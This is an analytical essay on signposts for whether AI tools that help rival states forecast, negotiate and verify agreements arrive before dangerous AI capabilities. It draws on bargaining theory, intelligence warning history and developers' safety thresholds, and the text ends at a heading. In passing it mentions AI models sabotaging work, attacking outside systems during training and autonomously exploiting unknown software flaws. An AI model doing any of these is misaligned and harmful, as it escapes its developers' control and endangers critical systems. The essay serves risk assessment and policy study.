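# Leading indicators for whether AI helps rivals coordinate before it enables catastrophe

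## What is being compared, and why does the order of arrival matter?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can lower or raise the risk of war and other mass harm. Governments and companies can use it to foresee trouble, make agreements and check that the other side keeps them. They and many others can also use it to break into computer networks, get help with biological weapons or build more powerful AI. Both kinds of use depend on the same general progress in AI, and the helpful ones won't necessarily come first.

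A *coordination capability* is an AI ability that helps separate parties foresee outcomes, find an agreement or check that everyone keeps it. For example, two neighbours whose shared fence is collapsing could each tell an AI assistant in confidence what they would pay and what they care about (one wants privacy, the other wants light), and the assistant could propose a fence and a split of the bill that both accept. A *dangerous capability* is an AI ability that could contribute to mass harm, such as advanced cyberattack, help with biological weapons, or automated AI research. For example, an AI system could find an unknown flaw in a common brand of home router and write a program to exploit it. Hijacking several million routers at once could knock out services a country depends on.

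Automated AI research is on that list even though it hurts nobody directly. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a working note from a research organisation concerned with preparing for advanced AI, ranks it as the most worrying ability of all. Once AI can do the whole job of improving AI, progress could become so fast that institutions have little time to respond to anything else, and a small lead could grow into a decisive one. A single general-purpose model can have both kinds of capability, so the two labels apply to abilities, not whole systems.

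### The case for protective tools first

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) argues that some AI applications reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), and that people should try to have them ready before the AI abilities that create the risk arrive. It sorts the promising applications into three groups. Epistemic tools, such as forecasting systems and automated fact-checkers, help people predict events and judge what to believe. Coordination-enabling tools help groups with clashing incentives act together. Examples include automated negotiators, treaty verification, and monitoring that confirms good behaviour without exposing secrets. Risk-targeted tools address a specific hazard, for example by automating AI safety research or stopping would-be attackers from synthesising dangerous viruses.

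Coordination capability, as defined above, includes the coordination-enabling group. It also includes forecasting, because rivals who expect different futures have trouble bargaining over them. It mostly excludes risk-targeted tools.

Speeding up these tools can matter even if general progress will produce them anyway. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concede that nobody is likely to bring one forward by decades, but markets leave gaps and take time to fill them. The possible gain may be only weeks or a few months for an obviously profitable application, and many months or even years for a neglected one. When AI is improving quickly, its abilities can change greatly in a few months, so a modest speed-up can reverse the order in which a hazard and its remedy appear. Developers can speed up a tool by collecting training data, building tests for the task, or writing the software that turns a general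 model into a usable product. They can also persuade the people who control computing power to devote some of it to the tool, and prepare institutions to adopt it. One organisation can do most of this alone, whereas delaying a dangerous ability often requires wide agreement.

The idea is an older one called *differential technological development*, which means influencing the order in which technologies arrive instead of the overall pace. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) treats the proposal as a case of this, but acknowledges that market investment or the next generation of models may soon overtake an early effort. In that case, a speed-up is worthwhile only if it comes at a critical moment or lasts long enough to compound. Another worry is that coordination tools could help a small clique as much as a peace conference, which bears on which tools to speed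 up.

Waiting for a much more capable AI to solve the problem could mean acting too late. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that some challenges will come before any superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) that reliably does what people want. Some remedies, including agreements to share power after superintelligence arrives, are feasible only if people work on them before then.

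The argument so far is based on the pace of AI progress. Whether a few months' lead in forecasting or verification would change what rival governments do depends on what stops them from agreeing now, and political science has a well-developed account of those obstacles.

### Why rivals miss deals that both would prefer

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon began with a puzzle about why wars happen. Because war is destructive, both sides would do better to agree beforehand to whatever division of the spoils it would produce. Leaders know this in advance, yet they sometimes fight anyway.

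His model has two states, A and B, and a prize worth 1 that they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p*, and the war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. Fighting is therefore worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A, which will refuse any smaller share. B expects 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> from fighting, so it will let A have anything up to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The bargaining range is the set of splits between those two limits, which both sides prefer to war. Its width is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so a deal exists as long as war costs anything. The result assumes that states do not gamble for its own sake and that they can divide the prize. Fearon thinks the second condition is easier to meet than it looks, because states can add money or other issues to the bargain. In 1898, for example, President McKinley explored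 buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

Fearon identifies two convincing reasons why the two sides may fail to find the range or settle inside it. First, states hold private information about their strength and willingness to fight, and each has reason to misrepresent it. Second, states sometimes cannot trust each other to keep a bargain.

In the first case, private information, war would lose each side the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize. A thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning, so it wants at least 0.6 of the prize. B thinks A's chance is 0.4, so it offers at most 0.5. No deal exists, even though each side is acting sensibly given its own estimate. If both are then given a forecast of 0.55 that they believe, A will accept 0.45 and B will offer up to 0.65, so any split that gives A a share between those figures is better for both than war.

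A deal exists whenever A's estimate exceeds B's by no more than the total cost of war, here 0.2. The original estimates were 0.3 apart, so a forecasting tool would have made a deal possible by closing a third of that gap. The forecast need not have been exactly right, provided both sides gave it enough weight.

Two perfectly rational states with the same evidence should reach the same estimate of how a war would go, so a lasting difference between them has to come from secrets. Real analysts also read the same evidence differently, because war is complicated and people have limited powers of reasoning. AI forecasts built on public evidence could help with this second kind of disagreement but could do much less about secrets. Fearon suspected that limited reasoning might be the more important cause, which is mildly encouraging for forecasting tools. He argued that if secret strength were often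 decisive, leaders in a crisis should sometimes treat a rival's stubbornness as evidence of its military strength, and he knew of no clear case where they had.

Talking does not reveal what rivals are hiding, because a state can get a better bargain by sounding tougher than it is. In Fearon's model, an announcement does not change the risk of war if the state gives up and risks nothing by making it. This happened in July 1914, when German leaders discounted Russia's warning that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia because they had expected some bluster.

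Evidence that shared beliefs reduce fighting is hard to find because past rulers' private beliefs are hard to measure. In *Learning When to Fight*, Tchaouchev (2025) addresses this problem by studying the fall of Constantinople in 1453, when Ottoman cannon broke the best fortifications in Europe. Until then, many Europeans had believed their own walls were safe. News of the siege spread slowly, so he could compare places that heard sooner with places that heard later, using 357 sieges in Western and Central Europe between 1443 and 1463. Regions one standard deviation closer to the city, as measured by transport costs, saw about one fewer siege on average in the following decade. The effect was strongest just after 1453 and faded as the news reached everyone. Tchaouchev's explanation is that attackers and defenders now agreed on what cannon could do, so defenders gave in sooner. The result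 fits Fearon's account well, but even a forecast with an accurate record will be easier to dismiss than news of a city that had already fallen.

### When a better forecast does not help

Much depends on who sees the forecast. Suppose that only A receives the figure of 0.55, while B stays at 0.4. A will now accept as little as 0.45 and B will still offer up to 0.5, so a narrow range of deals becomes possible. This happens because the forecast was bad news for A, the side that received it.

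Good news kept private has the opposite effect. Suppose both sides initially put A's chance of winning at 0.4, and both would accept any share for A between 0.3 and 0.5. Then A alone acquires a forecasting system that correctly puts A's chance at 0.7. A's minimum rises to 0.6 while B's best offer stays at 0.5, so A's better knowledge has removed a deal that was available when both sides were wrong.

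| A's chance of winning, as each side sees it | A wants at least | B offers at most | Splits that suit both (A's share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.7, B: 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | none |
| Both: 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| A: 0.55, B: 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| Both: 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

If A showed B the new forecast, B would discount it, because B would expect A to produce a high number whatever the system had found. Sharing the evidence behind the number might reveal the plan that makes 0.7 correct. Japan was in roughly this position in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win a war, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about its own recently reformed army. As Fearon tells it, the Japanese repeatedly offered compromises but could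 not convince the Russians that Russia needed one. The Russians would not have believed a bare claim of strength, and Japan would have hurt its chances by explaining how it meant to win.

Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026), in a separate paper also called *Learning When to Fight*, model a state that can pay to learn its own strength in secret before its rival makes a final offer. If learning is very expensive, the state stays ignorant and peace holds. If learning is cheap, the state always learns, and it fights when it is stronger than the offer allows for. The risk of war is highest at intermediate costs, where the rival cannot tell whether the state has learned its strength. Secret learning can also prevent a war, when a state discovers it is weaker than it thought and accepts an offer it would otherwise have refused. Gibilisco and colleagues have military exercises and weapons tests in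 mind, not AI, but AI forecasting would plausibly make this kind of learning cheaper. If it is expensive today, the risk of war could rise before it falls. A forecasting system that both sides consult may therefore reduce that risk more than a more accurate one that each side uses in secret.

AI advice in negotiation could help with a related difficulty, finding a deal that all parties would accept. This is trivial when the parties are dividing one prize and know each other's limits. Real talks involve many issues and parties, little time, and positions that nobody wants to reveal, so the parties can miss a deal they would all accept. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a possible system in which each party has an AI delegate, and a neutral AI mediator hears both sides' secrets, keeps them confidential, and looks for terms both would accept. It also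 notes that today's systems are not secure enough for high-stakes talks.

Even with a perfectly discreet mediator, each side would have an incentive to misrepresent its limit. Suppose that A would accept 0.45 and B would concede 0.65, that neither knows the other's limit, and that the mediator splits the difference between the limits they report. If both are honest, A gets 0.55. If A claims to need 0.57 and B is honest, A gets 0.61. B has the same incentive to exaggerate, and if B also claims it can concede no more than 0.53, the mediator finds no deal, even though many would have been acceptable to both. Better rules can reduce this incentive. However, Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, prove that, under some weak conditions, no bargaining procedure with voluntary agreements brings the probability of war to zero. They also find that uncertainty about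 a rival's strength is much harder to overcome than uncertainty about its costs. AI mediation could therefore make war less likely, but it could guarantee peace only if one of the proof's conditions did not hold.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two states can agree about every number and still fight. Suppose that A wins with probability 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.4 if B does. A settlement must give A at least 0.6 to keep it from attacking, but no more than 0.5 to keep B from attacking, so no settlement can do both. These are the same figures as in the earlier quarrel, but here neither side is mistaken, so no forecast can help. Fearon doubts that such a large first-strike advantage has often caused war by itself. He thinks that, more commonly, a smaller one narrows the bargaining range and makes other problems harder to solve.

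Shifts in power are the more common problem. Suppose a prize yields 1 every year and both sides value next year's yield at nine-tenths of this year's, which makes the whole stream worth 10. A's chance of winning a war is 0.55 now and will be 0.7 from next year on. If B fights today, it expects 45 per cent of the stream minus its 0.1 cost of war, or 4.4. If B waits, the most A can give it this year is the entire prize, worth 1. From next year, A will be strong enough to take 0.71 annually, and the 0.29 a year left for B is worth only 2.61 today. Waiting therefore brings B at most 3.61, so B fights. In general, B prefers war when δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)², where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are A's chances of winning now and later, *c*<sub>B</sub> is B's cost of war, and δ is the value of next year's yield relative to this year's. A would gladly promise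 to take less later in return for peace, but B has no way to hold A to that promise once A is stronger.

Advanced AI could produce an extreme case of this. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two mechanisms to a race for superintelligence and finds the problem of promises more serious. The winner might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no coalition could punish it for breaking its word. The essay puts the chance of such an advantage above one half if only one country reaches superintelligence, though this is a personal judgement. It also warns that openness can backfire, because a country that learns more about a rival's AI programme may fear it more. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries after gaining such a lead. It concludes that it would be hard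 to convince adversaries who are sure of the worst, and that the promise is more workable while they remain uncertain. Forecasting tools can reconcile two governments that disagree about who would win a war today, but they can also remove the doubt that was keeping a declining power from attacking.

Verification is the coordination capability that bears most directly on promises. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt imagine AI inspectors that both sides trust not to leak what they see, which would remove one reason for refusing inspection. But detecting a breach does not enforce the promise. If Russia had promised restraint in the Balkans before 1914, Austria could have seen every breach and still had to tolerate it because Russia was stronger. Verification helps most when the agreement limits the growth of power and breaches are detected while the other party can still respond. Fearon notes that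 a rising state can even gain by giving up some of its new strength, because doing so avoids an attack, and the same logic would apply to a checkable limit on AI development.

The order of arrival matters in the model because a dangerous capability can change the bargain. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI-assisted cyberattack, if defence does not keep up, could make some forms of conflict cheaper, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect. If the cost of war falls from 0.1 to 0.02 for each side, the bargaining range shrinks from 0.2 to 0.04. Estimates of 0.57 and 0.52, which differ by 0.05, are then no longer close enough for a deal. New military technology also tends to spread faster than the knowledge of how to use it, as Tchaouchev observes, which gives rivals more to disagree about. A forecasting or verification tool that would have been good enough before such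 a change might therefore be inadequate after it.

A weapon can also have the opposite effect. If it makes war worse for both sides, it widens the range, which is how deterrence works. The model covers only states that bargain with each other. A lone attacker with a pathogen is not looking for a settlement, so coordination helps against that threat only indirectly, through the controls that governments agree on.

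### Four meanings of "outpacing"

It is ambiguous whether coordination capabilities are "outpacing" dangerous ones, because the word has more than one meaning. It could mean reaching a higher level of skill, but there is no common scale for comparing an AI system's skill at negotiation with its skill at breaking into networks. It could also mean improving faster. A negotiation tool that goes from 5 to 40 per cent on its test in a year is improving faster than a hacking tool that goes from 80 to 90, but it may still be useless when the hacking tool becomes dangerous.

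Earlier arrival compares the dates when an AI system first passed a bar that people had set beforehand. Earlier real use compares the later dates when the responsible body had *fielded* the tool, meaning that it was using the tool in routine, authorised work, beyond demonstrations and pilots. The two comparisons can produce opposite orders. Suppose developers demonstrate a treaty-verification tool in March 2027, a dangerous cyber capability appears that September, and an inspectorate begins routine use of the verification tool in March 2029. Coordination is then six months ahead on arrival but eighteen months behind on use.

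From here on, "ahead" and "behind" mainly refer to when capabilities arrive and when they are used. Dates share a unit, which skills do not, and the argument for protective tools depends on which capabilities come first. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add in a footnote that getting the capabilities in the right order is not enough, because people must also build the systems that rest on them in time. One determined user can do harm with a dangerous capability soon after it exists, but a shared forecast or a verified treaty does nothing until at least two parties accept it, and they may have to change budgets, laws and habits first. The most informative comparison is therefore often between the date a dangerous capability arrives and the date a coordination tool is actually used. Skill and speed of improvement can help predict those dates, though a rising test score is better evidence of when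 a tool will be ready than of when a foreign ministry will rely on it.

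## What makes a signal a leading indicator?

If a treaty inspectorate relies on an AI tool every week, the tool has clearly arrived, but a government deciding now whether to pay for such tools needs earlier evidence. A *signpost* is an observable event chosen in advance as evidence about which course the world is on. A *leading indicator* is a signpost that changes before the outcome it predicts, and the *lead time* is the gap between the two. Economists and intelligence analysts have looked for leading indicators for decades, and many plausible ones have proved unreliable.

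### Early signs of a recession

In the 1930s Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns, of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, listed statistics that tend to change direction in a regular order as the economy grows and shrinks. The Conference Board, a business research group, now publishes the main US indexes of such statistics. Its *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* (2001) sorts them by timing. Leading indicators turn before the economy does. Housing permits are an example, because a builder needs a permit before hiring a crew. Coincident indicators, such as employment, turn with the economy. Lagging indicators, such as the average duration of unemployment, turn afterwards and help to confirm that a change was real. For an AI verification tool, a leading indicator might be an inspectorate hiring people to run it, a coincident indicator might be the first round of inspections that relies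 on it, and a lagging indicator might be a court citing its results years later.

The Conference Board expects a good indicator to follow the business cycle closely, keep a consistent lead or lag, make economic sense, rest on reliable data, move fairly smoothly and come out promptly. No single statistic fully meets these criteria, so the Board combines ten into a leading index.

Even the index gives false alarms. A popular rule treats three monthly falls in a row as a warning of recession. The Conference Board's table shows thirteen such runs between 1959 and 1999, leaving out periods when the economy was already in recession. Seven began two to nine months before a recession, two began only as the recession did, and four were not followed by a recession within a year. Waiting for a fourth monthly fall cuts the false alarms from four to two but gives no warning of the recessions that began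 in 1980 and 1981. A rule that also requires a steep fall and declines in more than half of the ten components signaled all six recessions of the period, with one clear false alarm and two borderline ones. In 1981 and 1990, however, it signaled only as the downturn began.

Economists could check these rules against six recessions, but there is no series of past AI transitions, so forecasters have to estimate an AI signpost's lead time mostly by reasoning about which events must come before others. Intelligence analysts who try to foresee surprise attacks face a more similar problem, because such attacks are rare and each differs from the last.

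### Warnings that came early or that nobody believed

*Warning Intelligence* (1987) draws on Cynthia Grabo's 30 years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense. During the Soviet threats of the late 1940s, especially the blockade of Berlin, American analysts began to list the things a country might do before going to war. Each entry on these lists is an indicator, and evidence that it is happening is an indication. By the time Ramsey and Boerner wrote *A Study in Indications Methodology*, a once-secret American study, the list had 123 entries. One was active reconnaissance by aircraft, submarines or ships, and analysts counted a Soviet aircraft's flight over the carrier *Constellation* as an indication of it.

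Analysts once sorted these entries by how long before a war each should appear, but they largely gave this up because the timing varied too much. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May. The Soviet Union made all its preparations for the 1956 intervention in Hungary within a few days.

Variable timing produces false alarms even when analysts are right about the plan. In the months before May 1940, Hitler repeatedly scheduled and postponed an attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. The Dutch military attaché in Berlin had a well-placed German informant, and some of the resulting warnings were correct when he passed them on. But so many dates passed without an attack that neither the French nor the Dutch had alerted their forces when the Germans invaded on 10 May. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues against sorting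 warnings simply into successes and failures, and cases like this support that argument. People could similarly stop heeding repeated warnings that a dangerous AI capability is months away.

At other times people see the signal and explain it away. Chinese troops were fighting in Korea by late October 1950, but they held back their main offensive for a month. Grabo writes that the delay helped convince the American side that the Chinese would not attack at all, and its forces kept advancing towards the Chinese border. She attributes such mistakes mainly to preconceptions. People accept evidence that fits what they already believe, demand far more of evidence that does not, and assume that a rival will act as they would. Batchelder writes in *Combating Surprise* that an official review after the 1973 Arab-Israeli War called the American analysis "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong".

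These cases suggest that analysts should decide how much weight to give a signal before it appears, when they have less reason to explain it away. The cases cannot show how often indicator lists work, because an attack that a warning prevented leaves little evidence for historians to find.

### Five tests for a signpost

A useful leading indicator appears before the outcome and is much more likely if coordination comes first than if catastrophe does, or vice versa. Outsiders can see it, it is hard to game, and a decision depends on it.

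How far ahead a signal must come depends on how long the response takes. The Casualty Actuarial Society (2019), a professional body for insurance mathematicians, uses a scale on which one to three months' notice allows only a quick, tactical response and more than six months allows a well-planned one. Those cut-offs may suit an insurer, but governments can need years to negotiate and staff an inspection regime.

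Bayes' rule shows how far a signal should move an estimate of whether we are in a world where coordination is ahead of danger or one where it is behind. The shift depends on how much likelier the signal is in one world than in the other. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes key quantities in catastrophic AI risk as contested, so **all the numbers in this example are invented**.

Start with a 30 per cent chance that coordination is ahead. Suppose that an AI model then gets a top score on a difficult test of general reasoning, and that this had a probability of 0.8 if coordination is ahead and 0.6 if it is behind. In 1,000 imaginary worlds, coordination is ahead in 300, of which 240 produce the score. It is behind in 700, of which 420 produce the score. Coordination is therefore ahead in 240 of the 660 worlds with the score, or about 36 per cent. As a formula:

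P(ahead | signal) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.36

Suppose instead that two rival governments publish inspection findings based on the same AI tool, and that the probability of this is 0.4 if coordination is ahead and 0.05 if it is behind. This happens in 120 of the 300 worlds where coordination is ahead and 35 of the 700 where it is behind, so the estimated probability that coordination is ahead rises to 120 in 155, or about 77 per cent.

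| Invented signal | Probability if ahead | Probability if behind | Estimate if it appears | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top score on a general reasoning test | 0.8 | 0.6 | 36% | 18% |
| Rivals publish findings from a shared tool | 0.4 | 0.05 | 77% | 21% |

The shared tool is less likely than the test score in both worlds, but it is eight times as likely in one world as in the other, whereas the test score is only a third more likely. General progress in AI improves both kinds of capability, so a milestone that it would produce in either world is weak evidence of which capability is ahead, however impressive the milestone is. This applies to a good score in forecasting or negotiation too, if the same new model would also be better at breaking into networks.

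The Casualty Actuarial Society suggests using several mildly informative indicators together. Three signals as weak as the test score would raise the estimate from 30 to about 50 per cent, but only if they are independent of one another within each world. If three test scores all rise because one company released a better model, the second and third add almost no evidence.

Ramsey and Boerner tried to measure how well military indicators could distinguish one kind of crisis from another. They asked five people with experience of warning problems to rate 28 indicators against seven possible explanations, including surprise attack, limited war and a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. A rating of +2 meant that the indicator strongly supported the explanation, and −2 that it counted strongly against it. When they compared the average ratings of eight of the indicators, limited war and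 guerrilla war had very similar patterns, so those eight would have done little to distinguish the two. The raters also disagreed about several indicators, partly because they understood the seven explanations differently, and clearer definitions removed much of that disagreement. Two people can likewise disagree about whether coordination is "ahead" because one means arrival and the other means use.

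The third requirement, that outsiders can see the signal, matters most when no signal has been seen. Suppose rivals publish only a quarter of their shared inspections, whichever world they are in. A published inspection still raises the estimate to 77 per cent, but the absence of one lowers it only to 28 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent it would reach if rivals published them all. Diplomats have good reasons to keep their methods private, so a lack of public reports about AI in negotiations is weak evidence that nobody uses it.

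A signal can also become less informative when people know that others are watching it. *Goodhart's law* holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it as a target. If a funder rewards ministries for the number of AI pilot projects they run, ministries will start small pilots and relabel old software, and the count will rise without any change in how they negotiate. Gaming weakens a signal by making it more likely to appear even when coordination is behind. If governments learned that a joint inspection finding won them praise and began to stage them, the probability of seeing one when coordination is behind might rise from 0.05 to 0.3. Seeing one would then raise the estimate only to 36 per cent, the same as for the general test score.

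Adversaries may also fake or hide signals. Grabo notes that simple tricks often work, such as describing troop movements as an exercise or offering talks on the eve of an attack. She trusts a sudden, massive military build-up more, because countries rarely accept the expense and disruption unless they expect to need force. Fearon's point about announcements that are easy to make also applies here. An inspectorate that retrains its staff and stakes a formal accusation on an AI tool gives better evidence than one that issues a press release about the tool.

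Finally, someone should be prepared to act differently depending on the answer. In Grabo's account, a warning that stays in an analyst's head is useless, and decision-makers must know they have been warned and trust the source enough to act. Suppose a government would propose a verified limit on AI development only if it thought AI was more likely than not to help rivals coordinate before it enabled catastrophe. With the invented numbers, no general test score could change that decision, but the shared inspection tool could. Agreeing on the response beforehand also makes the signal harder to explain away.

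### Scoring questions by how far they would move a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find informative signposts systematically. Its paper *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with three superforecasters (people who have been exceptionally accurate in forecasting tournaments) and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a world population below 5,000, and then named earlier events that would change that probability substantially. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events that shows how the final probability changes as each one happens or fails to happen.

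The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answers. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each one. The researchers then made a shortlist using these judgements and rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, and 11 experts worried about AI each answered a few. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

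A question's score is the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that its answer would remove on average. The score depends on how likely the event is and how much it would change the person's forecast. One superforecaster gave an event a 0.5 per cent chance but would have raised their estimate of the probability of extinction from 0.1 to 10 per cent if it happened, so the question scored 25 per cent for them. On the same scale, the invented test score above would remove about 3 per cent of the uncertainty about who is ahead, and the shared inspection tool about 15 per cent.

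Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones (p = 0.025). The ratio was eleven for questions due between 2050 and 2070, but there were so few questions and people that this could easily have been chance (p = 0.10). The highest score was 6.3 per cent, for a scenario in which AI unintentionally kills more than a million people and the world's response fails to reduce the risk of a repeat. The second highest was 3.6 per cent, for AI systems preventing large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money by 2030. No popular question scored above 0.3 per cent, and questions about chess-playing language models and AI-made films scored approximately zero.

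The low scores for chess and films fit the Bayes example, but not every general milestone did badly. Rapid growth in revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, came third with the superforecasters at 1.7 per cent. A question about machines matching human intelligence by 2040 scored 4.2 per cent with the experts but only 0.1 per cent with the superforecasters. Someone who thinks very capable AI is itself the main danger would learn something about extinction from such a milestone. They would learn less about whether coordination is ahead, because the milestone would bring both AI-assisted coordination and AI-enabled catastrophe closer.

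The ranking of individual questions is fragile. One person's answers produced most of the 3.6 per cent score, a single strong opinion also lifted the top question, and none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. The scores also reflect how people expect to change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking in 2030, when the first deadlines fall, whether the forecasters update as they predicted.

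The experts and superforecasters began very far apart, with average extinction estimates of about 17 and 0.25 per cent. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, they would also change their estimates in response to different evidence. Sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI abilities, while worried experts cared most about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Both groups ranked the same 2030 question first, which was whether AI systems would shut people out of voting, travel or their own money. That makes it a better candidate for a shared indicator than a question only one group would accept.

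Informative signals may also come late. The experts' scores averaged 5.9 per cent for questions due between 2050 and 2070 but 0.6 per cent for those due by 2030 (p = 0.043). The superforecasters' scores showed no such gap, but their highest-scoring question requires a million deaths, and a government that waited for that evidence before changing course would be too late to prevent those deaths.

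## How is the arrival of a dangerous capability dated?

The largest AI developers try to date the arrival of a dangerous capability before a disaster reveals it. They publish policies that set, in advance, the capability levels at which a model would need stricter protection. A *threshold crossing* is a finding, by a developer or an outside evaluator, that a model has reached one of these levels or that they can no longer rule this out. Crossings have dates, so they are the natural way to date the arrival of dangerous capabilities. But a date may mark either when testers observed an ability or only when they could no longer rule it out.

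### What the developers watch for

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement, and sets two levels of capability. A model rated High would make known routes to severe harm considerably easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model rated Critical could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must protect it during development too, because a thief could copy the model before release or the model could attack outside systems during training.

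OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two conditions, either of which makes a model Critical in cybersecurity. The first is that the model, without human help, finds flaws unknown to a program's makers and turns them into working attacks, at every level of severity and in many well-protected critical systems. The second is that the model, given only a broad goal, devises a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carries it out from start to finish. The conditions don't specify how many systems count as "many" or how new a strategy must be, so a test score alone can't settle whether a model is Critical.

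Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July 2026.

| Threshold | What a model could do | What Anthropic plans in response |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Filters on conversations, exemptions only for trusted users, defences against theft of the model |
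| New chemical or biological weapons | Stand in for rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | The same protections over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on early detection |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Public reports on the models' abilities and tendencies and on how Anthropic monitors them |
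| Automated research | Replace top research teams or dramatically speed up their work | Ambitious security projects, central logs of all critical AI development, outside review of risk reports |

None of the planned responses is an automatic halt. Anthropic does promise to delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

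For now, Anthropic applies the automated-research threshold only to research on AI itself. Its models could cross the threshold by becoming able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Alternatively, Anthropic could "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. This progress must also be double what the company would otherwise expect, and automation must plausibly be responsible for much of the increase.

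Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, since twice the effort rarely yields twice the progress.

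### The record so far

The earliest crossings were in biology, and they were precautionary. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), against people who wanted help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these protections, but it could no longer rule this out. In June 2025 OpenAI described the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached the High level in biology. The next month it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High without definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

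Cybersecurity followed in February 2026, when OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as High in that area. In April the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of its simulated attacks on a company network. Anthropic recorded no threshold crossing because none of its four thresholds concerns cyberattack, so a timeline based only on formal threshold findings would have missed this important event. The security commentary site ai.rud.is (2026) found the same gap in Anthropic's August risk report, which gave cyber abilities no chapter or rating of their own even though they drove more of the changes than anything else.

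OpenAI did make a formal finding about its next model, Astra, in two stages. On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and it announced this the next day. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

By then OpenAI had more evidence. Astra had a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. These examples are strong evidence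 of the ability that the first condition describes. OpenAI used its judgement to generalize from a browser and an operating system to "many" critical systems.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus quoted in Zinner (2026), *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, concluding with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the assessment is about a single model and the amendment is about where the company's research is heading.

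| Date | Company and model | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | May need ASL-3 protections | Precaution |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Treated as High in biology | Precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | First model treated as High in cybersecurity | OpenAI's own assessment |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Critical in cybersecurity not ruled out | Early tests and expert opinion |
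| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Abilities seen in tests |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic, research as a whole | AI progress at double the normal rate | Expected progress |

### Four weeks from warning to release

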